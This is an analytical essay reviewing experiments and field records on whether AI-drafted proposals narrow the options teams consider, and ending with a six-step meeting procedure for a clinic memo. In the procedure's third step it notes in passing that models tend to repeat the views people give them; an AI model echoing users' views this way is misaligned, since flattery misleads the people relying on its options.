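The experts could be wrong. The models agreed with one another much more than the experts did, but ten similar models can easily share the same mistake. Either way, a company that uses AI both to write and to evaluate proposals could miss an effect that its own experts would notice.

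### Lists, drafts and a missing condition

The experiment supports giving teams AI while they are still looking for options. It is weaker evidence for opening a meeting with an AI draft, because the AI's task during the search was to provide as many ideas as possible, in answers of no more than 250 Chinese characters. More than half of the early teams' requests were for new options. In the model, a draft with one main proposal, like the clinic's memo, adds one idea to the pool instead of sixteen, so most of the screening premium disappears.

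Unlike ordinary meetings, the procedure also protected teams from premature closure, because they were not supposed to decide anything for the first 15 minutes. Maier's groups found more options under a similar rule. An AI list might do more harm in a team that could stop at the first acceptable option.

The early and late conditions also differed in the AI's instructions as well as its timing. The AI was told to provide many ideas in the early stage, and to refine and evaluate them in the late stage. Huang and colleagues regard this change as part of what late access means in practice. Late teams might have found better new ideas if their AI had still been told to provide many.

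The experiment lacked the group that matters most for the question of order, one whose members think alone, then consult AI, and then choose. The late teams are a poor substitute because they got AI after the search was supposed to be over. Under the researchers' model, a group that thought alone first would probably lose little. Suppose that members spend the first five minutes of the search writing down their own ideas, and that the team ends up with 4 of its own and 12 from the AI. With the same assumptions as before, the screening premium is 0.41 points for a pool of 16, compared with 0.46 for a pool of 20. The team would lose about 0.05 points but keep its own ideas in the pool.

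The value of keeping those ideas depends on what the members know. Students who have to combine a refrigerator with a calendar have little information that the AI lacks, so they may lose little by replacing their ideas with the AI's. The clinic's nurses, however, know which patients can't get time off work, so their ideas may be much better than the AI's on some points. A model that treats every idea as a draw from the same distribution can't represent this difference.

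### An AI peer that posts without being asked

A brainstorming experiment at a Swiss university seems to support a more negative conclusion. La Scala, Berney and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Joins the Brainstorm*, studied 96 students in 23 groups who were working on semester projects related to the United Nations' development goals. The groups had 15 minutes to post short, anonymous ideas on a shared electronic board. In some groups, GPT-4o also posted ideas as an "AI peer", and the board marked these as AI-generated.

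Half of the conditions used a live board, where every idea appeared immediately and the AI peer added one idea for every three from the students. In the other half, the students worked in rounds and saw each other's ideas only when a round ended, and the AI peer added two ideas per round.

The paper's results are less general than the claim in its abstract that exposure to the AI's ideas reduced both the number and the originality of the students' ideas. The table shows the effect of the AI peer in standard deviations, with the range that has a 94% probability of containing the true effect under the researchers' statistical model.

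| | Live board | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas per student | −0.61 (−1.22 to −0.07) | 0.16 (−0.37 to 0.67) |
| Originality of students' ideas | −0.17 (−0.44 to 0.10) | −0.24 (−0.51 to 0.01) |

The evidence that the students had fewer ideas is clear only for the live board. Their originality may have fallen slightly in both settings, but both ranges include zero.

Even the clearest result is uncertain, because La Scala and colleagues analysed individual students and ideas without accounting for the groups they came from. Members of a group influence one another, and each condition had only about six groups. Each condition also had its own classroom and facilitator, either of which could have produced some of the difference. The students could talk as well as type, and some had brainstormed about their project before the session.

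The researchers think that AI ideas appearing on the live board interrupted the students' thinking, much as waiting for others to finish speaking does in a meeting. This would explain why the number of ideas didn't fall when students worked in rounds. It also fits the earlier experiment by Chan and colleagues, in which suggestions far from people's current line of thought slowed them down. To explain the possible fall in originality, La Scala and colleagues suggest that students may have tried less hard because the AI's ideas were so good. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's ideas averaged 0.64 for originality and the students' ideas averaged 0.44.

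Without an AI peer, students on the live board produced many more ideas than those who worked in rounds, a difference of 0.79 standard deviations. But ideas posted in rounds attracted more direct additions from others (an average of 0.43 per idea, compared with 0.13 on the live board). With an AI peer, the number of ideas was about the same in both formats, so the AI peer seems to have removed the live board's main advantage.

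The students rated the system as more enjoyable and more useful when the AI peer was present, including on the live board, where they contributed fewer ideas. A team's satisfaction with AI is therefore not a reliable sign that its members are still thinking for themselves.

#### Fewer ideas from people, or fewer ideas?

The two experiments conflict mostly because the researchers counted different people's ideas. La Scala and colleagues counted how many ideas each student had, whereas the headline result of Huang and colleagues covers all the ideas in the pool, including the AI's. If Huang's team had counted only the students' own ideas, they would have reported that introducing AI early reduced the number by two thirds.

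On the live board, the AI peer added one idea for every three from the students, so the total would shrink only if the students' own output fell by more than a quarter. The average originality of the whole board probably rose. If the AI peer lowered the originality of the students' ideas by the estimated 0.17 standard deviations, their average would fall from 0.44 to about 0.41, but the board would average about 0.47 with the AI peer's ideas included. The AI peer may therefore help a team that only wants good ideas, but may not help one that needs its members' own knowledge.

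Another difference is that Huang's students asked the AI for ideas when they wanted them, while the AI peer posted whether or not anyone needed help. A memo read before a meeting doesn't interrupt people as the live board did, but an AI system that comments on a shared document while they write might.

Neither experiment measured how varied a team's whole pool of ideas was. Huang and colleagues measured variety only in the final submissions, where timing made little difference.

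A team can improve its result by finding more options or by developing the first one better, so evidence that AI improves a team's work doesn't show whether the team considered a wider variety of options. One prominent example of such evidence is *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at Procter & Gamble by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite to show that the benefits of AI extend to teams. Huang and colleagues also point out that when people have AI throughout an experiment, the results combine the effects of early and late use, in proportions that depend on when people choose to use it.

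### Discussing a problem before or after seeing the AI's answer

The clinic's manager could also let the team talk first and hand out the memo afterwards. Natali, Marconi and colleagues compared these two orders in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, using 19 logic puzzles with four possible answers each. The students saw what looked like a chatbot, but the researchers had written its answers in advance. Six of the answers were wrong, and all six came after a run of nine correct ones that was meant to build trust.

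All team members first had a minute to answer each puzzle alone. Some teams then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to discuss it and decide. The others discussed the puzzle for a minute, agreed on an answer, and then had another minute to reconsider after seeing the AI's. The teams that saw the AI's answer first got 79% of the puzzles right, and the teams that talked first got 75%. The AI alone got 68% right, and individuals who used it without a team got 69%.

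The results for the two orders differed by less than one puzzle out of 19, and there were very few teams. The paper describes six teams of four, but its statistics imply seven teams. The AI-first teams also started out better. Their members' initial answers, weighted by confidence, were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% in the other teams. The teams that talked first therefore improved slightly more (25 points against 21).

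Results from the teams that agreed on an answer before seeing the AI's help separate the effect of discussion from that of AI. Discussion alone raised their accuracy from 50% to about 58%, and seeing the AI's answers then raised it to 75%. These teams were less likely than the AI-first teams to give up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI, but more likely to stick with a wrong answer when the AI was right. The radiologists in Fogliato's study showed the same trade-off.

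Natali and colleagues suspect that talking before seeing the AI's answer can entrench a group's opinion, so that the group gives too little weight to the AI. But the teams that talked first also had only half as long to consider the AI's answer, which could have had the same effect. Because all the students had already answered alone, the experiment can't show what happens when a team sees the AI's proposal before anyone has thought about the problem. It also can't show whether a team overlooks options, because the students could see all four answers.

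The researchers found that the AI misled groups less often than it misled individuals. In earlier work by Chiang and colleagues on predicting whether offenders would reoffend, however, people relied on AI more in groups than alone, according to *The Enhancement Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Group Decision-Making* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2024). Natali and colleagues add that many of those groups began by discussing the AI's recommendation. Groups may find it easier to reject bad advice on a logic puzzle because one member can demonstrate the answer to the others. Members cannot do that during a meeting when the question is whether an offender will reoffend or whether evening appointments will work.

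### Agreement in groups that never talk

Zhou and colleagues had 120 students, in 12 groups of ten, estimate quantities such as the number of people in a street photograph or the calories in an ice cream. The students answered each question in four rounds without communicating, and saw their group's average between rounds. For some questions, they also saw an AI prediction before the third or fourth round.

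AI made the groups much more accurate. The researchers gave points for estimates close to the true value, and a group's total per round rose from about 43 to about 66. Accuracy was almost the same whether the prediction came before the third or the fourth round. The students' estimates also seemed to move closer together with AI, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.058), and timing had no clear effect on this either.

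Zhou and colleagues count closer agreement as a benefit, since a group needs some agreement to decide. But as in the clinic example, where five people had read the same memo, a shared AI estimate brings people's views closer together whether the estimate is right or wrong.

The researchers also conclude that groups become more confident when the AI prediction comes earlier. Each student gave three estimates per round, and the researchers measured confidence by how close together these were. The increase was statistically significant when the prediction came before the third round but not when it came before the fourth. This is weak evidence for an effect of timing, because the two increases could be the same size. Students who saw the prediction earlier also had an extra round to settle on an answer.

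Even the earlier AI prediction in this experiment came after two rounds of estimates. The finding that timing made little difference therefore applies to people who had already committed to a number and seen what the rest of the group thought. It may not hold for people who see the AI's number first.

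## Records of real decisions and reports from workplaces

The experiments with AI mostly compare people who received AI ideas with people who had to find their own. In a real organisation, people without an AI draft might adapt an existing plan rather than search for ideas. If the clinic's manager hadn't asked an AI system for a memo, they might have brought a reminder plan copied from a neighbouring clinic, and the team would have spent its hour correcting that instead. How much an AI draft can narrow decisions therefore depends on how widely people searched before they used AI.

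### One idea was already the norm

Paul Nutt, a professor of management at Ohio State University, spent two decades reconstructing how organisations made decisions. In *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999), he analysed 356 decisions by managers in the United States and Canada on matters such as new products, equipment, prices and staffing. He separately asked the person responsible for each decision and a colleague to describe the steps taken, and kept only the cases in which the two could agree on an account. The table shows how the decisions began and how many lasted.

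| Starting point | Share of decisions | Still in use after two years | Still in full use after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ready-made idea | 37% | 56% | 42% |
| Analysis of a problem | 26% | 55% | 44% |
| An objective | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| Evidence that others perform better | 7% | 96% | 92% |

The managers in the first two rows, 63% of the total, settled on one solution early and considered no others. In one case, a company offered an air-conditioning manufacturer a licence to sell a solar heat pump if the manufacturer would develop a missing part. The manufacturer spent eight years trying to make the part, and nobody checked whether the heat pump would increase sales.

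Analysing the problem worked no better than starting with a ready-made idea, which is surprising because Maier's groups did better when they discussed the problem first. Nutt's explanation is that managers defined the problem hastily and then looked only for solutions to that problem. For example, officials in Ohio who faced a growing backlog of benefit appeals decided to process similar claims together, but later discovered that a loophole in the law had accidentally made more people eligible. Managers who set an objective, such as lower costs, left open how to reach it. At the clinic, the objective "fill more appointments" would leave more options open than "stop patients forgetting", which the AI memo starts with.

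Managers developed several options in fewer than 20% of the decisions. Those decisions succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the rest. There were at most 71 of them, so the 14-point difference has a margin of error of at least 12 points either way. Nutt's published rates are also not entirely consistent. Of the 133 decisions in the last two rows of the table, 75% lasted. But when he groups the same 133 by how managers looked for options, his rates imply that only 66% lasted.

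Popular accounts give somewhat different figures for how often decision-makers consider only one alternative. Chip Heath says in *Making great decisions* (2015) that leaders consider exactly one in 70% of important strategic decisions. *Smarter Executive Decision Making Is Within Reach*, in strategy+business, credits Nutt with finding that 29% of organisations considered more than one. Both figures probably come from Nutt's 1993 study of 168 decisions, *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making*. Heath and his brother Dan cite it in the notes to their book *Decisive*.

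The same notes, published by Heath Brothers (2013), report that success rose from 51% to 100% when organisations used a first round of vendor proposals to learn about the field and then searched again. The 100% is based on nine decisions, and nine successes in a row would happen about one time in 20 even if the true success rate were 72%.

Organisations like these usually consider only one option, so an AI draft can hardly reduce the number. It could still make organisations more alike if clinics that used to copy different neighbours now all get the same plan from AI.

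Copying other organisations also had problems. A medical centre in Minnesota studied how one in Iowa organised its governance, but the Iowa centre had a statewide monopoly on specialist care for the poor, so its structure was little help. When managers copied a single organisation, 59% of decisions lasted, compared with 71% when they combined the practices of several. With only 25 and 21 cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. An AI draft may draw on many organisations' practices and still fit none of them, or it may fit better than a plan copied from a neighbouring organisation.

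### Did the extra options cause the success?

In the stopping model described earlier, a team that accepts the first option it sees does as well as one that looks at ten, because both accept only options worth more than 80. The lower success rate of decisions in which managers considered only one option therefore suggests that many of them overrated their first idea. But managers chose how to decide, so the two kinds of decision may have differed in other ways.

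For example, some managers gave the people affected a part in the decision. They did this in 18% of Nutt's cases, and 80% of those decisions lasted, compared with about 55% when managers relied on persuasion or orders. Suppose that involving people is all that matters, and that managers did so in 60% of decisions with several options but in only 5% of the others. The success rates would be

0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 55% = 70%

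with several options, and

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 55% = 56%

with one. These are the rates Nutt found, although in this example the number of options has no effect. The 60% and 5% are invented, but they would mean that managers involved people in about 16% of all decisions, close to the real figure.

In *Investigating the success of decision making processes*, Nutt (2008) analyzed 202 decisions. Managers who worked out what they wanted and then looked for options succeeded more often than managers who imposed an idea, whatever the urgency, importance or resources. So time pressure and lack of resources can't fully explain why managers who consider fewer options fail more often. But Nutt compared whole approaches to a decision, and skilled managers may also do many other things better.

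Nutt's measure of success also complicates the results, because he counted a merger as a success if the companies completed it, whether or not it paid off. Decisions that stayed in use tended to get better ratings for their value. But Nutt also points out that rejected options help to confirm the merits of the preferred one, so a second option might make colleagues more likely to accept a plan without improving it.

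Hindsight is less of a problem here than in the case histories of groupthink. Nutt seems to have recorded the steps before the two-year results were known, although the managers would often have had some idea of how things were going.

### Diagnoses that nobody considered

Medical reviewers can compare what a doctor considered with what the patient turned out to have. For *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon collected 100 errors from autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. Premature closure was the most common cause. Inadequate knowledge was uncommon, so presumably many of the doctors could have thought of the right diagnosis.

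The errors had almost six contributing factors each, so early closure was seldom the whole explanation. According to *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, 28% of the cases involved only mistakes in thinking, 19% only problems with the organisation, and 7% neither. Both contributed in the remaining 46%.

These figures can't show how dangerous it is to stop early, because the sample contained only wrong diagnoses. If doctors stopped early in 60% of the cases they got wrong and also in 60% of the cases they got right, stopping early would be unrelated to the risk of error. The reviewers also knew that each diagnosis was wrong, which makes it easy to conclude that the doctor should have kept looking.

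A more recent study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, started with patients instead of known errors. Two clinicians reviewed records from five Swiss hospitals in random order and found diagnostic errors in the care of 52 of 347 patients. In 40 of the 52 cases, the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis, the equivalent of the right option missing from a team's pool of options.

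This doesn't prove the doctors stopped too soon, since some might not have thought of the diagnosis however long they searched. An AI system that lists possible diagnoses could help in either case. To find out how much early closure adds to the risk, reviewers would also have to record how many alternatives doctors considered for the 295 patients without errors.

### Offices that draft with AI

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft federal transport regulations, which is very close to the AI-first order. The report drew on internal records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work. One of them took this to mean that the staff's job would be to proofread. Another employee said the department had already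 used AI to draft an aviation rule that was not yet published.

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for outside review in 30 days. He said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule from Gemini, and added, "We want good enough." In the stopping model, this deliberately lowers the standard for accepting a draft. That can be sensible when delay is harmful, but some of these rules help prevent plane crashes and gas pipeline explosions.

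Working fast with AI doesn't always lead to worse judgments. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* reports an experiment in which 348 people compared start-ups. Deadlines and AI each changed what people took into account, but neither detectably changed how well they predicted which start-ups would succeed.

The order would also matter less if officials had already decided what a rule should require and used Gemini only to write it up. In the demonstration, however, the presenter typed in keywords for a topic that an audience member had suggested. One employee recalled that the resulting document seemed to lack the text of the regulation, so it is hard to say how much of a rule's content would have come from Gemini. ProPublica's account doesn't mention staff writing down other ways to regulate before seeing the draft.

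In Britain, far more officials have tried an AI assistant, but they chose when to use it. For the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 20,000 employees received licences for Copilot, which can draft documents, emails and slides. The government asked participants how far they agreed with statements about their work and their experience of the tool, and held five focus groups, one with policy staff.

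Two departments also published their own evaluations. In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade looked for the tool's risks and benefits and the groups who would benefit most. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 30% to randomly selected staff and the rest to volunteers, as Computing reported in *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. About 300 people agreed to let the department analyse their data. They produced slides more than seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting.

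Civil Service World's *Copilot* reports that an evaluation of the tool found the largest time savings on written tasks, but no evidence of higher productivity. Smith's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* describes a Department for Work and Pensions trial with 3,549 staff, in which the department reported gains in efficiency, job satisfaction and perceived quality of work.

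These results don't show whether officials considered fewer options. Someone who saves an hour on a policy paper may have spent less time typing or less time thinking about other options. The evaluations also couldn't show when colleagues first saw AI text. An official can start a paper with Copilot or use it only to shorten the last paragraph, and the paper's readers may not know which.

Even less is known about AI-written papers that teams read before meetings, or about AI-written design documents, because companies rarely publish either. The field experiment at Procter & Gamble assessed the solutions people produced but not the options they had passed over.

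### What people believe about timing

In *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence*, Qadir and Khan (2026) surveyed 140 engineering students at Qatar University and asked whether consulting AI before, during or after a group's own work makes a difference to learning. Forty-nine percent said that timing makes a "big difference", 41% said that it matters "sometimes", and 5% said that it doesn't matter.

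The students answered during the second of two 50-minute classes built around the human-first order. Groups of four or five wrote and sorted their own questions before asking an AI system for different perspectives on one of them. Later they drew a diagram of a topic and asked what was missing from it. Their teachers had told them that AI was meant to add to the group's reasoning, not replace it. After these classes, most students were unlikely to say that timing was unimportant.

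It is also unclear from the students' answers which order they thought was better. Qadir and Khan write in their abstract that timing significantly affected learning outcomes, but they had no comparison group and did not test what the students had learned. They acknowledge both limitations. The groups' diagrams would be more informative than the survey. Each group had a diagram before the AI criticised it, so a researcher with copies from before and after could count what the groups added and how much of it came from the AI.

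In *The AI Law Professor*, a column for lawyers, Tom Martin warns of a "First Draft Trap". He argues that a lawyer who starts from an AI draft has let the AI choose the direction, the framing and the legal theory, and that everything afterwards is editing. Martin teaches law and runs LawDroid, a legal AI company, so he presumably knows how lawyers use such tools, but he gives no data about them. His evidence is the wheel-of-fortune experiment described earlier, but a competent legal draft deserves more weight than the random number in that experiment.

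One of Martin's examples suggests that premature closure is avoidable. He praises senior partners who read a junior colleague's memo and notice the argument it leaves out. Partners were doing this long before AI, so a draft doesn't have to stop a reader with enough experience from looking for other arguments. Junior colleagues may be at greater risk, because they can now start by correcting a drafted legal theory, whereas they once had to work one out themselves.

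Martin advises asking the AI for three fundamentally different strategies, with the best argument for each and its most serious weakness, and telling it not to write a draft yet. The lawyer would then have at least three options and could add others. But the AI would still be the first to describe the problem. In the INSEAD trial with business students, alternatives had less strategic focus when AI had helped to define the problem. The AI's three strategies might therefore share an assumption that the lawyer would have questioned.

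### The records that are missing

No published field study seems to have counted the options that teams considered before and after they began using AI drafts. A study could do so if it had records of the options each person had in mind before opening the draft, the request to the AI and its first answer, the options raised in the meeting, and the reasons for dropping them. Version histories and chat logs contain some of this. The options people had in mind before opening the draft are the hardest to recover, because people seldom write them down.

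Counting the options in finished documents wouldn't reliably show how many a team had considered. Nutt (1986), in *The Conduct of Decision Making*, describes executives who chose site visits or literature reviews that would make a favoured idea look good. Some also commissioned evaluations to produce arguments for a decision they had already made. AI makes it much easier to give a false impression of deliberation. It can add three plausible alternatives to a memo in seconds, so the memo lists four options although the team considered only one. Researchers would need to know when each option first appeared and whether anybody estimated its costs or argued for it.

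US agencies normally publish an analysis of alternatives for their most important regulations, so researchers could compare the analyses for rules that began as AI drafts with those for earlier rules. Here too, though, an AI system may have written the analysis as well as the rule, in which case a longer list of alternatives would be weak evidence that officials had considered more of them.

A fair comparison also needs similar teams with and without AI. The Department for Business and Trade chose some of its Copilot users at random. A department that chose whole teams this way could compare their policy papers with those of the teams not chosen. If 20% of decisions involve several options without AI, roughly as in Nutt's sample, and AI drafts reduce this to 10%, researchers would need about 200 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. In his early work, Nutt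 spent about 20 hours reconstructing each decision. At that rate, 400 decisions would take 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person.

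## Trials of remedies and a procedure built from them

A manager who can't wait for a field study of that size has to rely on smaller trials of remedies. Most measured whether people followed bad advice less often or whether more group members took part. None counted how many options a team considered before choosing, so they provide only indirect evidence for a procedure against premature closure.

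### Making people think before they accept advice

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting people so that they think before accepting advice. The study analysed data from 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

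When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three forcing designs combined. The share who picked the right ingredient was 8% with immediate advice and 27% with forcing. People without AI got 49% right on the same meals, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

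Across all the meals, however, accuracy was almost the same without forcing (56%) and with it (57%). Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, this implies that forcing lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%. The radiologists who answered first showed the same trade-off.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Answering first still has a practical advantage for a team because it leaves a written answer that can go on the list of options.

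Later findings are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy demanding thought. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, mentions findings that forcing may increase uncritical reliance on automated advice.

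*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial most like the clinic's meeting about a memo. The 214 participants did writing tasks for which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to answer short questions about the plan's assumptions, another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third had to do both.

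Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. Combining the two kinds of question seemed ineffective or even harmful. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a team's impression may be a poor guide to which questions work. At the clinic, a question about assumptions might show that the memo assumes patients miss appointments because they forget. The experiment didn't test whether people who notice such an assumption then think of another plan.

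### AI that asks questions instead of rewriting

An AI system can also leave more of the work to the person. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared several ways of doing this. (Sebastian Maier is not the Norman Maier who studied group discussions.) They asked 486 people for a new use for car parts such as cameras, sensors or speakers. One group worked alone, and a second chatted freely with GPT-4.1. In a third, people wrote an idea of up to ten words and the model rewrote it. In a fourth, the model suggested alternatives and ways to develop them.

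In the fifth group, the model offered analogies and facts about car parts to help people reach three alternative ideas, then asked questions about the one they chose. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the results. The table shows the averages. Distance is an embedding-based measure of how far each idea lay from the others in its group.

| | Quality | Distance from others' ideas | Sense of ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
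|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.1 | 57 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 5.0 | 50 |
| AI rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.0 | 41 |
| AI makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.2 | 58 |
| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.7 | 60 |

Rewriting and questions both improved quality, and the difference in quality between them could be due to chance. Compared with no AI, questions increased variety, measured as the distance between ideas, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and rewriting reduced it by about as much. The researchers didn't test these two comparisons, but the published averages and standard deviations suggest that neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Questions took much more effort than rewriting, but hardly more than working alone.

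Rewriting is the condition most like an AI draft. The researchers read 20 conversations from each AI condition, and in 90% of the rewriting conversations, the person accepted the new version without developing it further.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with 640 people, who proposed products for students costing less than £40. The quality findings held but the variety findings held only in part, although they write that all the key findings held. Questions again produced more varied ideas than one-step rewriting, by 0.39 standard deviations. But this time suggestions beat one-step rewriting on variety by 1.04 standard deviations, so they produced more variety than questions, the reverse of the first experiment. Suggestions did not improve quality in either experiment.

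In both experiments, one-step rewriting produced the least variety of all the ways of using AI. Its higher quality ratings may also have had little practical value. In the second experiment, students said they were slightly less likely to buy the rewritten products (2.24) than products people had invented alone (2.34). Products developed through questions scored 2.51.

This is the only trial of a remedy here that measured the variety of ideas. Each person submitted one idea, so it measured variety across people. The health ministry that wants ten clinics to try different plans could apply the result fairly directly. Within one clinic, six members who each worked with an AI system that asked questions might bring a more varied set of ideas to the meeting, but the participants in these experiments did not meet.

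### AI as facilitator, critic or ally in a group

Some remedies aim to get group members to share more of what they know. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The full set of facts, ten per city, favoured one city, but the researchers distributed them so that each member's own facts favoured another. The groups had ten minutes to discuss by text. Some had no facilitator, some saw a reminder to share information, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, which posted a message every 90 seconds.

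Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without one. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of those without it. One possible reason is that the AI called on people by name in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. The AI wrote about 550 words in ten minutes, and participants found it more distracting than a human facilitator.

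The extra facts did not lead to better choices. The best city was chosen by 23% of the groups with the AI facilitator and 31% of those without a facilitator. That difference could be due to chance, but the results make a real improvement of more than about 7 percentage points unlikely.

Alsobay and colleagues also calculated how often groups would have chosen the best city if they had counted the advantages and disadvantages their members mentioned and picked the city with the best balance. They would have done so in 63% of groups with the AI facilitator and 60% of those without one. Groups with the facilitator fell 77 percentage points short of always choosing the best city. By this calculation, facts that nobody mentioned would account for 37 of those points, and the way groups weighed the facts for the other 40. Groups gave too much weight to facts about the city that everyone had favoured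 at the start. A clinic team that has read a memo about reminders could likewise give too much weight to facts about reminders, even if its members mention every fact that supports evening appointments.

Another approach is to have AI argue against the favoured answer. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 350 people in 120 small groups, who predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Everyone made their own prediction, saw an AI model's prediction and then discussed the case. In some groups, a critic based on GPT-3.5 challenged either the model's prediction or the majority's view. The critic either asked questions only at the start of the discussion or joined in throughout.

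Only the critic that challenged the AI's prediction throughout made groups detectably more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047), which is at most about 7 percentage points, or half a case out of the eight that each group judged. With four kinds of critic tested, the probability of at least one such result by chance is up to nearly one in five. None of the critics significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong AI predictions, although the AI was right in only 56% of cases on average.

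The critic also had social drawbacks. Members of the groups that did best rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a critic. They also wrote about 200 more words. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument caused some discomfort. Every case had only two possible answers, so the critic couldn't suggest a new option.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied people who disagree but have little power. They formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", told the seniors they could award the junior a bonus, and gave the two roles reasons to prefer different options. Every group made one decision without AI and another with an AI system that posted counterarguments. In half the groups, the junior could also send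 the system private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

The juniors rated the experience 4.9 out of 7 with AI counterarguments, compared with 3.8 without AI. With private messages the rating fell to 2.9, and the juniors also felt less safe to speak. Many saw their own points ignored because they seemed to come from a machine. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Only 12 juniors tried each version, and the groups still chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues gave the groups three options, so this trial too tested who influences a choice rather than how many alternatives a group finds.

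### Several AI advisers

A team could also consult more than one AI system. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this in *More Isn't Always Better* with 348 people, who each made 50 predictions about incomes, reoffending or speed dating. Participants answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time.

Three advisers were better than one in two of the three tasks. In the income task, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further, and when the five advisers split three to two, people's answers did not detectably improve.

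A single dissenting adviser made people more independent, but also less likely to correct their own mistakes. In the income task, when a person was right and the majority of the panel was wrong, they kept their answer 60% of the time if one adviser dissented and 21% of the time if all three agreed. When the person was wrong and the majority was right, they corrected themselves 46% of the time with a dissenter and 90% of the time without one.

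Tsuchiya and Baba picked advisers that were equally accurate but often disagreed, and the predictions again had only two possible answers. Language models from different companies share more of their preferences than these advisers did, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence that they are right.

| Remedy | Tested on | Main change | Range of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, clicking or waiting | Individuals | Less following of wrong advice, no overall gain in accuracy | Fixed lists |
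| Questions about a plan's assumptions | Individuals | Less over-reliance | Not a main outcome |
| AI that asks questions | Individuals | Better ideas than without AI | More variety across people than with one-step rewriting |
| AI facilitator | Groups | More facts, wider participation | Fixed at three |
| AI critic of the AI's advice | Groups | Slightly higher accuracy, longer discussion | Fixed at two |
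| AI counterarguments for a dissenter | Groups | More satisfied juniors | Fixed at three |
| Three AI advisers | Individuals | Higher accuracy in two of three tasks | Fixed at two |

### A procedure for a policy memo

The six-step procedure below against premature closure therefore has to draw mostly on the earlier experiments about order, private idea generation and screening. None of the experiments tested all six steps together, and the last column of the table shows how much support each step has.

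| Step | Policy memo | Design review | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree the question | State the aim and the suspected causes | State the requirements | Tested in teams without AI, and with AI only in individuals |
| 2. List options privately | Three options each | Possible faults, and one other design each | Tested in teams without AI, and with AI only in individuals |
| 3. Keep the lists from the AI | Give it the question and the facts | Give it the requirements | Tested only in individuals |
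| 4. Ask for several distinct options | Six to eight, with no draft yet | Three or four other designs | Inferred |
| 5. Merge before the screen | One list in one format | One list of faults, one of designs | Tested in teams for AI ideas, inferred for private lists |
| 6. Compare late options with those kept | Replace the weakest or drop the newcomer | Add late faults, compare late designs | Inferred |

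At the clinic, the manager would open the meeting with "How can we fill more appointments?" rather than "How should we remind patients?" The team would then spend five minutes agreeing on what counts as success and what might be causing the missed appointments. This follows Norman Maier's rule of discussing the problem before proposing solutions, and the results of the INSEAD trial suggest that the team should do this without AI.

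Each member then takes five minutes to write down three options, with a line on why each might work. Members should know from the start that they will have to explain how they reached their decision, since process accountability seems to help only if people expect it.

Meanwhile, someone asks an AI system for options in a new session. The prompt should leave out the members' lists and the manager's preferred plan, because models tend to repeat the views people give them. It needs local facts, such as attendance by time of day and how far patients travel. Without these the options will be generic, and the team may reject them for that reason alone. Nobody reads the answer until all the lists are in.

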